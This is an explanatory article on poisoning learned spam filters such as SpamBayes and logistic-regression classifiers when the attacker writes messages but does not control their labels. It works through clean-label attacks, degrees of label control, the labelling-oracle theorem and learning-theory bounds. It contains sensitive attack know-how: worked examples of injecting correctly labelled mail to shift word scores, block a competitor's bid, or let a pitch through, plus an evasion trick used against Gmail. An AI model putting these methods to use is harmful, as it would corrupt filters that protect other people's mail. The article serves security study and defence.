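# Poisoning a spam filter without control of the labels: user feedback as the labelling oracle

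## How a spam filter learns from labelled mail, and how it can be poisoned

A spam filter is a program that lets through the email people want, which engineers call ham, and diverts unsolicited bulk email. In the mid-1990s, when commercial bulk mail began to overwhelm mail servers, administrators fought it with handwritten keyword filters and rules, and later with shared blocklists of known spammers. *Agentic AI* (2026) recounts the subsequent shift to classifiers, which are programs that learn to tell spam from ham using large collections of past messages.

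A learned spam filter is trained on messages labelled spam or ham. Anyone can send mail to a mailbox, so anyone can supply some of these messages. Poisoning means corrupting the filter by influencing the data it learns from. An attacker who does this by mail writes the message, but someone else, often the recipient, usually labels it. How much harm the attacker can do without choosing the label depends on how the message and label together affect the filter, which is easiest to see in a filter simple enough to work through by hand.

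### The training loop

SpamBayes, an open-source filter from the early 2000s, shows the loop in its simplest form. A fresh copy files most mail as "unsure" because it has no examples yet. The user marks each received message as ham or spam, and the program updates a database of how often each word appears in each kind. According to SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009), the filter classifies most mail correctly after about 20 messages of each kind. From then on, the user mainly corrects mistakes, and those corrections also update the database. The project recommends training on recent mail because both people's interests and spam change.

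An organisation can run the same loop for all its users at once. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, a 2008 Berkeley paper by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, considers a company that filters all its employees' mail with one copy of SpamBayes and retrains it periodically, for instance every week, on everything they receive. Each retraining recomputes the word scores from the labelled messages, and the filter uses the new scores on the following week's mail. A message to one employee can therefore affect how the filter treats everyone else's mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) counts this periodic retraining among the openings for an attacker.

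### From word counts to a verdict

SpamBayes first splits a message into tokens. Most are words from the text; others are short strings it builds from links and header lines, such as one for the approximate number of recipients. It records only whether a token occurs in a message, not how many times.

For every token w the program then needs four counts. N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of spam and ham messages that contain w. The raw score of the token is

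P_S(w) = [N_S(w) / N_S] / [N_S(w) / N_S + N_H(w) / N_H]

The score of a token w runs from 0, if w has occurred only in ham, to 1, if it has occurred only in spam. It is the share of spam that contains w, divided by the sum of that share and the share of ham that contains w. (Nelson and colleagues print the same fraction with numerator and denominator multiplied by N_S N_H, the product of the numbers of spam and ham messages.) Suppose a training set has 3,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, and the word "invoice" appears in 300 of the spam and 50 of the ham. The shares are 10% and 5%, so the score is 10/15, or about 0.67. Raw counts would give 300/350, or about 0.86, which is higher only because the training set contains more spam than ham. Robinson, who introduced the method in his 2003 article *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, wanted to remove this effect so that each message would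 be judged by its own content.

A word that has occurred in a single spam message and nowhere else has a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. Robinson therefore pulled every score toward a prior guess x:

f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))] x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))] P_S(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, and s sets the weight of the guess. Robinson suggested starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1. With these values, a word that has appeared only in spam scores 0.75 after one message and about 0.95 after ten, and a word that has never appeared scores 0.5.

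To classify a new message E, SpamBayes drops the tokens with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, which carry little evidence, and keeps at most 150 of the rest, those furthest from 0.5. It combines the n tokens that remain by a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests:

H(E) = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S(E) = 1 − F(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I(E) = (1 + H(E) − S(E)) / 2

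The sums run over the n tokens, and F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the scores, and the chi-square distribution gives the chance of a product this small if the scores were random numbers between 0 and 1. Many words typical of ham make the product tiny and drive H toward 0. Many words typical of spam drive S toward 0 in the same way. The message score I is therefore near 0 for ham and near 1 for spam. (SpamBayes' *Background Reading* swaps the letters H and S.) Words in real mail are not independent, as Robinson acknowledged, so I is an index of evidence, not a true probability.

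The filter classifies a message by comparing its index, I, with two thresholds that the user can adjust. An index up to 0.15 means ham, one above 0.9 means spam, and anything between is unsure. Suppose three tokens remain after the selection, with scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. H is 0.993 and S is 0.032, so I is 0.98 and the message is spam. Adding a single word with a score of 0.05, one that has occurred almost only in ham, lowers I to 0.74, which is unsure.

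The wide middle band is deliberate. When somebody forwards a piece of spam to a friend while discussing spam, the message contains strong evidence of both spam and ham, so H and S both fall close to 0 and I ends up near 0.5. Robinson thought caution was right in such cases. But ham that lands in "unsure" also matters when judging attacks. Nelson and colleagues treat it as nearly as bad as ham marked as spam, because the user must either search another folder for it or pick through doubtful mail in the inbox.

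### Poisoning and evasion

The added word in the example above is a small case of evasion, in which the attacker alters a message until it gets past the current filter, without changing any of the filter's token scores. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes, from Google's side, a spammer who did this to Gmail. When a message repeated the same multipart attachment, Gmail displayed only the last copy, so the spammer put an invisible copy before it and filled that copy with the names of reputable domains. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) covers attacks of the same family on six newer filter designs, all of them neural.

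Poisoning changes the scores themselves. For example, a filter might be trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages, with a supplier's name appearing in four of the ham messages and none of the spam. With Robinson's starting values, the name's score f(w) is 0.1. An attacker then sends ten messages containing the name, which enter the training set as spam. At the next retraining, the score rises to 0.70. The name, which used to be evidence of ham, now counts as evidence of spam in the supplier's next message, even if the supplier writes exactly as before.

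Learning methods commonly rely on training data and later data coming from the same distribution. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, attribute the whole security problem to this assumption. An attacker can break it by sending unusual mail either while the filter is still learning or after it has been trained.

### Which errors the attacker wants

Barreno and colleagues call attacks that influence training "causative" and those that leave it alone "exploratory"; in the case of mail these correspond closely to poisoning and evasion. Their taxonomy also sorts attacks by the kind of error that the attacker is after. An availability attack makes the filter block ham, and an integrity attack makes it accept spam. Either can be targeted, which means that it concerns one message or a narrow type of message, or indiscriminate, which means that it concerns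 mail at large. With poisoning as the method, the combinations look like this:

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| **Availability** | A contractor sends spam full of a competitor's company and product names, so that the filter blocks the competitor's bid. | An attacker sends spam stuffed with everyday vocabulary, so that the filter blocks ham of every sort. |
| **Integrity** | A spammer with one sales pitch ready first sends harmless messages made of the same words, so that the filter lets the pitch through. | A spammer with many versions of a pitch does the same, and is content if the filter misses any one of them. |

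An attacker's motive can't be inferred from the kind of error the attack causes. Somebody who wants to sell watches may well choose an availability attack, since users who keep losing good mail switch the filter off and then see all the advertisements. An attacker can also block good mail without poisoning the filter. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a large campaign, so that bounces, holiday replies and angry complaints bury the victim's real mail. They also regard each distinction between attacks as a matter of degree, especially the one between targeted and indiscriminate attacks.

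Huang and colleagues later widened "availability" to cover any flood of errors, in both directions, that makes a system useless, and added attacks on privacy as another class. The narrower sense is more useful for mail because the two kinds of error differ so much in the harm they do. Microsoft's *Built-in security features for all cloud mailboxes* lists service targets of catching more than 99% of spam and keeping the ratio of false positives (ham that the filter takes for spam) below 1 in 250,000.

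### What a large mail service runs today

SpamBayes relies on one classifier, which works on the tokens in a message, whereas a large service applies several checks in sequence. Microsoft 365 first checks the sender's reputation, which stops most spam. It then scans for malware, applies the customer's own mail rules, and finally runs the filters that examine content for spam and phishing. Reputation is more useful now than in the 1990s because authentication standards such as SPF and DKIM let a receiving server verify that a machine may send mail for a domain.

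Gmail has a similar design. Bursztein listed a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and a few techniques that Google keeps secret. The aim is to make a spammer get past all of them with the same message. The signals include the sender's network address and domain, as well as users' actions. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, calls user feedback, such as marking a message as spam, key to the process.

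Email providers have since added language models to these systems. Google trained one on phishing, malware and spam, and Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reports that it increased the amount of spam blocked by 20% and that the daily volume of user reports under review grew about a thousandfold. Microsoft has used a language model against phishing since April 2025, and the model stops a million phishing messages a day, according to Cohen (2025) in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365's Language AI for Phish*. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) points out that researchers know less about how well such models withstand attacks.

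Ten injected messages that would greatly change a word's score in a small SpamBayes database would have almost no effect on its score in a filter trained on mail from Gmail's more than 2.5 billion users. A reputation check may also reject the messages before they become training data. Success rates from experiments on SpamBayes are therefore a poor guide to how many messages an attacker would need against Gmail or Outlook.

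Filters still depend on labelled examples, sometimes very directly. In April 2026 Microsoft announced a folder that adapts to each user and collects newsletters and other legitimate bulk mail. If the user moves one message from that folder back to the inbox, later mail from the same sender stays out of the folder (Oquong, 2026, *Declutter and Defend*), so a single move acts as a label for that sender's mail.

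A linear classifier of the kind Bursztein mentions is fairly close to SpamBayes. It keeps a weight for each feature of a message, and training shifts that weight according to the labels of the messages in which the feature occurs. A neural classifier doesn't keep a separate weight for each feature, but training also adjusts its parameters to fit labelled messages. Words still matter. Google's *Learn how Gmail blocks your messages* lists "words that look like spam" and the sender's history as possible reasons for a block. The advantage of SpamBayes is that one can trace the effect of an injected message. The message adds one to N_S or N_H, and one to the matching count for every token it contains. The attacker chooses the tokens, and the label determines which set of counts goes up.

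## What it means for an attacker to control a label

An attacker controls a message's label if they can change the label without changing the message. The filter trains on pairs (x, y), where x is a message and y is its label, spam or ham. An attacker with full label control can add either (x, spam) or (x, ham) for any x. Without label control, the attacker picks only x, and the labelling oracle g labels it, so the training pair is (x, g(x)). The oracle may be a reader, a group of readers or a program.

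Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, describe such limits by a feasible set, which contains every pair that the attacker can get into the training data. For an attacker who faces a labelling oracle, they write it as

F = {(x, y) : ‖x‖ ≤ R, y = g(x)}

Here x is the message as a list of numbers, one per feature, and the bound R on its size rules out extreme inputs. Full control would remove the condition y = g(x), so each message would allow two possible message-label pairs instead of one. An attacker who controls the labels can therefore use every pair available to an attacker who doesn't, so losing that control can never help.

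### Degrees of control

Several positions lie between full control and none:

| Attacker's position | What the attacker can do | Mail example |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Add any message with either label | A dishonest administrator puts messages straight into the training folders. |
| Control of some existing labels | Flip a number of stored labels, but add no messages | An intruder drags 50 stored messages from the ham folder to the spam folder. |
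| Influence on the oracle | Make a label more likely, without deciding it | A spammer owns some of the accounts whose votes set the label. |
| Prediction of the oracle | Write x knowing what g(x) will be | A pill seller knows that readers report every pill advertisement. |
| No control, no foresight | Send x and hope | A stranger mails a company without knowing how it labels mail. |

The intruder in the table can label messages but not write them, the reverse of an attacker's usual position when attacking by mail. In the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls label flipping a simple strategy that works without knowledge of the model. However, an attacker may have to flip the labels on a large percentage of the training data to ruin a classifier this way.

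Influence on the oracle is a matter of amount. Let a stand for everything the attacker does apart from writing the message, such as clicking buttons in their own accounts, and let p(x, a) be the probability that x ends up with the label spam. The attacker's control over the label of x is then

C(x) = max p(x, a) − min p(x, a)

with the maximum and minimum taken over all the actions a that the attacker can afford. Full control gives 1 and no control gives 0. Suppose that a message goes to five accounts, two of which belong to the attacker, that the provider labels it by majority vote, and that each honest reader votes "spam" with probability 0.9. If the attacker's accounts vote "ham", all three honest readers must vote "spam" to outweigh them, which happens with probability 0.73. If the attacker's accounts vote "spam", one honest vote is enough, and the probability is 0.999. C(x) is therefore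 0.27.

Predicting a message's label doesn't let the attacker change it, so C(x) stays at 0, but the attacker can look for a message whose label will suit. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) built their StingRay attack on this principle in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* They point out that the attacker needs many injected examples if these hardly resemble the message to be misclassified, but that the oracle may give examples that resemble it closely a label that doesn't suit the attacker.

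### Neighbouring ideas

A point is *correctly labelled* if its label is the one a careful and honest reader would give. A pill advertisement stored as spam is correctly labelled, regardless of who sent it or why.

A *clean-label attack* is a poisoning attack in which every injected point is correctly labelled. The name comes from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018), which gives the example of a retailer that wants a company's spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can get material into the training data by emailing people inside the company. If it sends them unwanted advertisements full of the competitor's vocabulary, the recipients will correctly report these as spam.

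Shafahi and colleagues use "clean-label" for attacks in which the attacker does not control the labelling and the labels look right to an expert. Either condition can hold without the other. A dishonest administrator who controls the labels could poison a filter using only true ones. An outside attacker with no such control benefits from a wrong label when a hurried reader files a fraudulent invoice as ham.

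*Random label noise* consists of false labels that nobody chose for their effect on the filter. A user who means to archive a bank statement but hits "report spam" adds a false label to the training data. The next such mistake will probably involve an unrelated message, whereas an attacker who controls labels can make all the false ones push the filter in the same direction.

Security researchers also use "oracle" for a system that an attacker queries to learn from its outputs. A spammer might open an account with a mail provider, send drafts to it and see which ones land in the spam folder. This shows how the current filter classifies each draft, whereas g(x) is the label that the next filter will learn from. NIST lists the "query access" needed for such tests as a separate capability. It helps with evasion, but the drafts don't change the filter unless they also enter the training data.

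### Where researchers draw the line

Targeted poisoning is simple for an attacker who controls the labels. To block a competitor's bid, the attacker would add a copy of the bid to the training data, labelled as spam, and a filter that fits its training data closely would then block the original. NIST observes that researchers therefore mostly study targeted poisoning in settings where the attacker does not control the labels.

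Suciu and colleagues criticised earlier targeted attacks for requiring control of the labels, which real attackers often cannot determine. In their example, a malware author gets a sample into a detector's training set, but the engineers who train the detector decide whether to label it malicious. In other cases, the labelling oracle may be an antivirus service or a person who annotates images.

The same paper introduced the FAIL model, which grades attackers along four dimensions. Feature knowledge (F) is the part of the classifier's features that the attacker knows, algorithm knowledge (A) is what they know about the learning method, and instance knowledge (I) is the labelled training examples they have. Leverage (L) is the set of features they can modify. Someone attacking a large mail service might know that it uses words as features but not what else it uses, and have only a rough idea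 of its algorithms. They might practise on an old public collection of mail, and be able to rewrite the text of a message but not the history of the sending domain.

Label control is not one of the four dimensions. Suciu and colleagues assume from the start that the attacker lacks it in the poisoning attacks they study. Instance knowledge can still help, because an attacker who has seen many labelled messages can guess how the oracle will label the next one.

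Nelson and colleagues set different limits on the attacker in their attacks on SpamBayes. Their attacker can write any message body but not the headers, and every attack message enters training as spam. They justify the second assumption by considering how a victim might train the filter. A victim who labels mail by hand will label the attack messages as spam because they "genuinely are spam". One who retrains on all received mail will include them automatically. Even a victim who trains only on the filter's mistakes may include them, if the attacker can write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

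In the notation above, Nelson and colleagues assume that g(x) = spam for every attack message, so the attacker can't influence the label but can predict it perfectly. This assumes more than lack of control, since a recipient might label a stranger's chatty, harmless message as ham. They present the assumption as a restriction on the attacker, not as something their attacks need. They suggest that attack messages labelled ham could enable more powerful attacks that would put spam in the inbox.

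NIST's 2025 edition lists "label limit" among six attacker capabilities, alongside others such as control of the training data and source code. This is odd, since label limit describes something the attacker lacks. In a clean-label attack, according to NIST, the attacker "does not control the label of the poisoned samples", whereas in ordinary poisoning the attacker does. NIST calls the clean-label setting realistic when labelling happens outside the training algorithm.

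Under this wording, poisoning is clean-label if the attacker doesn't control the labels, whether or not the labels are true. The fraudulent invoice that a hurried reader files as ham would count as clean-label poisoning for NIST, but not for Shafahi and colleagues, who also require the label to look right. Nelson and colleagues' attacks meet both definitions, although NIST describes them under availability poisoning in general, not in its passage on clean labels. The wording may change. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on AI agents, on November 9, 2026, and is taking comments until December 18.

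*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) shows what an attacker can do with full control of a label. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a gap as it can. The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the label of the other, and then alters the copy, but not its label, in small steps, each chosen to raise the classifier's error on a separate set of examples. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single injected image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

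The mislabelled image did considerably less damage before the alterations, so the false label accounts for only part of the harm. The alterations also made the label look less false, because a 7 labelled as a 1 gradually came to resemble a 1. Biggio and colleagues still regard their assumption about labels as an important practical limitation, and they illustrate it with spam filtering. A spammer can send any message but can't guarantee how users will label it, so the message would have to meet further conditions to fool them. Biggio and colleagues left those conditions to later work.

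### Hard cases

In a shared filter, an attacker has more control over a label when honest readers disagree about it. If half the careful, honest readers of a newsletter call it spam and the other half enjoy it, there is no single correct label. In a personal filter the owner's opinion decides the label, but in a shared filter either label is defensible. If each honest reader in the earlier example votes "spam" with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, the same two attacker accounts can move the probability of a spam label from 0.125 to 0.875, and C(x) rises from 0.27 to 0.75.

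An attacker who owns the receiving mailbox can mail themselves and click "not spam". In a personal filter, this gives them full control of the label but is pointless, because it corrupts only their own filter. In a filter that pools everyone's clicks, the click counts as one vote, and its effect depends on how many other people receive the message and how the provider weighs their clicks. If the attacker sends the message only to accounts they own, no honest reader votes on it, and the attacker has full control of the label unless the provider discounts those accounts.

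If nobody opens a message, the provider could leave it out of training, treat the lack of a complaint as a vote for ham, or train on the filter's own verdict. Under any of these policies, the attacker may have no control over the label, but anyone who knows the policy can predict it, and no reader has checked whether it is right. If the provider trains on the filter's verdict, the current filter is the labelling oracle, and a spammer can query it by testing drafts on their own account.

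A pill seller who can't set labels, but knows that readers will report anything that sells pills, has no label control either. Yet SpamBayes counts tokens, and the seller can surround the pitch with any words they like. In the small filter described earlier, ten messages stored as spam turned a supplier's name into evidence of spam. Those messages could all be correctly labelled pill advertisements that mention the supplier. So an attacker who controls no labels can still choose words for readers to file under spam. But the seller can't get the pitch itself stored as ham as long as readers keep reporting pill advertisements.

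### An argument that poisoning by mail is a small threat

With these definitions, one can state exactly why somebody might expect little trouble from an attacker who writes messages but doesn't label them:

1. The attacker does not influence the labelling oracle.
2. The oracle labels the injected messages correctly.
3. Correctly labelled messages do little harm to the filter.
4. Therefore an attacker without label control can do little harm.

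The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Premise 2 describes how readers label when nobody interferes, and premise 1 is needed to rule out interference. A false premise would remove this reason for believing the conclusion, but would not prove it false.

Refuting premise 1 requires showing that an attacker can change the label of an unaltered message by a useful amount, without excessive effort or expense. Fake accounts that vote "not spam" would be evidence of that. Successfully predicting labels would not be evidence, because the pill seller does this without affecting them. If premise 1 fails for an attacker, that attacker has some control over labels and the argument doesn't apply to them.

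Readers' labelling mistakes are weak evidence against premise 2, at least if they are rare and follow no pattern. Much stronger evidence would be a kind of message that readers regularly mislabel and that an attacker can recognise in advance, since the attacker could then send it on purpose. The premise also assumes that a correct label exists, which is a separate problem for mail like the disputed newsletter.

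A single practical clean-label attack would refute premise 3 if it did serious damage in absolute terms, such as a lost contract or a filter that users switch off. Showing that the attacker does less harm than one with full label control would prove nothing, since no attacker without that control can do more harm than one who has it.

Such attacks exist for image classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of a pretrained image-recognition network to tell dogs from fish. They added one correctly labelled image to the training data, altered too slightly for a person to notice. The network then misclassified the target picture they had chosen. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and lowered overall accuracy by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

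The conditions favoured the attacker. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of another network, they needed about 50 poisoned images, and at best 60% of their attacks succeeded. Email also offers fewer ways to make a change that a reader won't notice, although the spammer who put an invisible copy of a message in front of the visible one managed it.

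Wang and colleagues proved that for some learners, the oracle's labels can determine whether an attacker succeeds. They studied a linear classifier that adjusts its weights slightly after each example, and an attacker who wants to move those weights to a chosen target. If the oracle's labels allow examples that push the weights straight toward the target, including arbitrarily weak pushes, the number of examples the attacker needs to get close to it grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. If no mixture of the pushes that the oracle allows points toward the target, the attacker can't reach it with any number of examples.

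## Why the label decides which way an injected message can push the filter

In SpamBayes, the label on an injected message decides whether the scores of its words rise or fall. Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and an attacker gets 101 more into the training set, or 1% of the enlarged set. All 101 contain the three words in this table, whose raw scores P_S(w) change as follows:

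| Earlier record of the word | Score before | Score after 101 messages stored as spam | Score after 101 messages stored as ham |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ham, 5 spam | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| 500 ham, 50 spam | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 5 ham, 50 spam | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.32 |

With the 101 spam labels in the top row, for example, the word occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.08%. It still occurs in 1% of the ham, so its score is 2.08/3.08, or 0.68. Robinson's correction for rare words would change the scores in the table by less than 0.01.

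The same 101 messages raise all three scores when labelled spam and lower all three when labelled ham.

How far a word's score moves depends on the word's record. The words in the top two rows start with the same score, but one is ten times as common, so the same 101 messages change its score much less. Rare words, such as the names of companies and people, are therefore the easiest to corrupt. A label that contradicts the record also has more effect than one that agrees with it. Spam labels raise the score of the word in the top row by 0.58, while ham labels lower it by only 0.06.

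The rule about direction has a small exception. Each message stored as spam adds one to the total number of spam messages, which slightly lowers the spam frequency of every word the message leaves out. A pill seller whose mail is always stored as spam could therefore lower the score of "pills" by sending messages that don't contain the word. But lowering the score of the word in the bottom row to 0.32 this way would take about 99,000 messages, compared with 101 stored as ham.

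Nelson and colleagues point out that a message's overall score, I, never falls when the score of one of its words rises. Injected messages labelled spam therefore push later mail that shares their words toward the spam folder. To get a sales pitch into the inbox, the attacker needs injected messages that share its words and are labelled ham.

### The same effect in logistic regression

Logistic regression is a standard way to train a linear classifier, which gives each feature a weight. Let θ be the list of weights, x the list of a message's feature values, and y the label, +1 for spam and −1 for ham. The filter multiplies each feature value by its weight, adds up the results to get θ·x, and classifies the message as spam if the total is positive.

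A filter that learns continuously can use online gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each labelled message so as to reduce the error on that message:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇ℓ(θ_t, x_t, y_t)

Here η is the step size, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the error grows fastest. With the usual loss for logistic regression, ln(1 + exp(−y θ·x)), the update becomes

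θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η y_t x_t / (1 + exp(y_t θ_t·x_t))

The denominator is always positive, so the label alone determines the sign of the update. A spam label adds a positive multiple of x to the weights, and a ham label subtracts one. The size of the step also depends on the label. If θ·x is 2, the filter puts the probability of spam at 0.88. A spam label then adds 0.12 ηx, because the prediction was already close to that label, while a ham label subtracts 0.88 ηx.

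If each feature is 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent, a message labelled spam can't lower any weight. An attacker whose mail always enters training as spam, as Nelson and colleagues assume, could therefore only raise the weights of such a filter. Even the slow method of leaving a word out would fail, because this update doesn't change the weights of absent words.

### Which filters an attacker can produce

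Wang and colleagues' theorem about labelling oracles depends on this effect. Their attacker wants the filter to have particular weights, θ*. The attacker knows all the honest training data in advance and can insert up to K points from the feasible set F anywhere in it.

The proof starts with a simplification. The update above depends on x and y only through their product yx. A message x labelled ham therefore changes the weights exactly as its mirror image −x would if labelled spam. One can replace every pair (x, y) by the single point yx and treat all labels as spam. Wang and colleagues call the result the one-sided form of the feasible set:

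F′ = {(yx, +1) : (x, y) ∈ F}

This set contains every direction in which a training example can push the weights. An attacker with full control of the labels can choose any point in the ball of radius R. A labelling oracle removes some of these points, and the remaining points determine which of three cases applies.

Let θ̃ be the weights that the filter learns from honest mail alone, and let θ* be the weights the attacker wants. The attacker can poison the filter rapidly if F′ contains a line segment that points in the direction θ* − θ̃ and comes arbitrarily close to the origin. About C ln(λ/ε) points are then enough to bring the weights within a distance ε of θ*, where λ is the length of θ* and C is a constant that depends on the step size and the lengths allowed.

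To do this, the attacker repeatedly sends a point that is a multiple γ of the remaining gap, θ* − θ_t. The update then gives

θ_{t+1} − θ* = (θ_t − θ*) × [1 − ηγ / (1 + exp(γ θ_t·(θ* − θ_t)))]

For a suitable γ, the factor in square brackets stays between 0 and some fixed number smaller than 1. The gap therefore shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each time, which is why the number of points grows only logarithmically. The gap also keeps its direction, so the attacker can keep using points from the same segment. These points move toward the origin as the gap closes, so the segment has to reach the origin.

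Let θ_0 be the weights before training. Suppose F′ lies inside a convex set G (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), and G contains no point in the direction θ* − θ_0. Then the attacker can't produce θ*, however many points they inject.

Training only adds positive multiples of points in F′ to the starting weights, whether the points are honest or injected. Any sum of such multiples is a positive multiple of a weighted average of the points. Because G is convex, it contains that average. If the sum equalled θ* − θ_0, G would contain a point in that direction, which contradicts the assumption.

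In intermediate cases, F′ contains points in the right direction but none close to the origin, and the outcome varies. Wang and colleagues give examples with a single weight of 0.5, a target of 1 and a step size of 1. An attacker who can choose any value for x needs only one point, x = 1.63. If the only available point is x = 10, each copy moves the weight by less than 0.07, because the filter already gives such a message a spam probability close to 1. Wang and colleagues give a lower bound of 8 points for this case, but computing the updates shows that it takes more than 200. If the only available point is x = 2.5, the first copy moves the weight past the target to 1.06, and the attacker has no point that lowers it.

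A filter that records words as present or absent can't be in the rapid case. A message with even one word has a length of at least 1, so the attacker can't make the message's push arbitrarily weak.

### A case with two features

Suppose a filter uses two features, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is positive for spam and negative for ham, and x₂ is irrelevant. Honest readers label messages by x₁, so g(x) is the sign of x₁. The filter starts with the weights (0, 0) and learns (1, 0) from honest mail, which reproduces g exactly.

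The most damaging target would be the reversed model, (−1, 0), which gets every message wrong. To reach it, the attacker must push the weight of x₁ below zero. But y has the same sign as x₁, so the first coordinate of yx is never negative. Every update therefore raises the weight of x₁ or leaves it unchanged, and no number of injected messages would reverse it. If the attacker could choose the labels, four messages would be enough, with a step size of 1 and message vectors of length at most 1.

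The attacker can reach the target (1.5, 2), which puts more weight on the irrelevant feature than on the real one. This requires moving the weights by (0.5, 2), and every point in that direction has a positive first coordinate, so honest readers will label it spam. Under the same limits, ten messages reach the target exactly. The first is roughly (0.24, 0.97), a message that is recognisably spam but has far more of the irrelevant feature than of the real one.

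The new model classifies the spam message (0.5, −0.5) as ham, because 1.5 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 is negative. If honest mail is spread evenly over all directions, the model misclassifies about 30% of it. By choosing targets that give x₂ even more weight, the attacker can bring the error close to 50%, but not above it, because the weight of x₁ stays positive. The attacker therefore can't completely reverse the filter with correctly labelled messages, but ten of them can still do serious damage.

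### Limits of the theorem

As the example shows, the impossibility result rules out reaching one exact target, but an attacker would usually be satisfied with any of many bad filters. A filter with the weight that overshot to 1.06 would behave almost exactly like one with a weight of 1.

The theorem also applies only to linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. In a neural network, a message labelled ham and its mirror image labelled spam generally have different effects, so the one-sided form can't be used. Wang and colleagues tested three other defences on four datasets, including film reviews and pictures of digits, but didn't test the oracle because they lacked suitable labelling functions for those tasks.

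Another limit is the assumption that the attacker cares only about the filter at the end of training. A real filter keeps learning from honest mail, which may undo the damage. Wang and colleagues analysed two extreme cases in which the attacker controls the labels and adds one message for every ten honest ones. With a single feature that is either 1 or −1, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of honest messages. With 10,000 features, and honest messages that each provide information about only one of them, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest messages. Rare words in mail are probably closer to the second case, because the filter seldom sees an honest message that would correct their weights.

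### What false labels cost any learner

The results so far concern particular learning methods, and another method might resist the same messages. Learning theory provides bounds that hold for every method. It usually assumes that one true rule gives every message its correct label, and that the learner knows a class of rules that includes it, such as all linear rules. The VC dimension d of a class measures its flexibility as the size of the largest set of messages that its rules can label in every possible way. For linear rules with k features and an adjustable threshold, d is k + 1.

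In the malicious noise model, an attacker controls a share q of the training examples and can choose both the message and the label. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that, for almost any class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below q/(1 − q). Suppose two rules disagree only about a group of messages that makes up a fraction e of the mail, and the attacker sends messages from this group with the wrong label. When q = (1 − q)e, each message in the group appears equally often with either label, so the data fit both rules equally well. Solving for e gives the bound. An attacker who controls 1% of the examples can therefore impose an error rate of about 1%.

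Random label errors are much less harmful than an attacker's. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy even if almost half the labels are wrong at random. Against an attacker, a learner can at best get close to the bound. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) gives an algorithm that does so for any class with a finite VC dimension. Its error is at most the contaminated share plus a margin that more data can make arbitrarily small.

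Correctly labelled injections don't impose a minimum error of this kind. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, consider an attacker who knows the true rule, looks at n honest examples and adds any number of others, all with correct labels. A learner that picks any rule in the class that fits all the training data then has an expected error of at most the order of

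d log(n/d) / n

The bound is the same as without an attack, because the attacker can't make the true rule look wrong, and any rule that fits all the data also fits the honest part. The error therefore shrinks as honest mail accumulates, even if most of the training set comes from the attacker.

This result seems to support the premise that correctly labelled messages do little harm, but it covers only learners that must fit all their training data. SpamBayes counts words and has no such requirement. Online gradient descent doesn't return to earlier messages, so in the two-feature example the filter learned weights that misclassified earlier training mail. A learner that had to fit all the data would have rejected those weights.

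Some of the best learners in theory are also vulnerable. The one-inclusion graph algorithm achieves an error of order d/n on honest data, which is the best possible. Larsen and colleagues constructed a case with d = 1 in which adding as many correctly labelled examples as there are honest ones raises its expected error to 1/4. The algorithm relies on training examples being interchangeable with the message to be classified, and an attacker who has seen the honest data can break this interchangeability. If the attacker must choose the injected examples before seeing the honest data, the algorithm keeps its optimal rate. The best error rate a learner can guarantee against an attacker who sees the honest data first is still unknown.

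### Steering the verdict on a chosen message

A low overall error doesn't protect a particular message. A contractor who wants to block one competitor's bid doesn't care how the filter treats other mail. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, therefore measured the *attackable rate*, the probability that an attacker could get a random message misclassified by adding correctly labelled examples chosen for that purpose. The attacker knows the training data, the true rule and the message.

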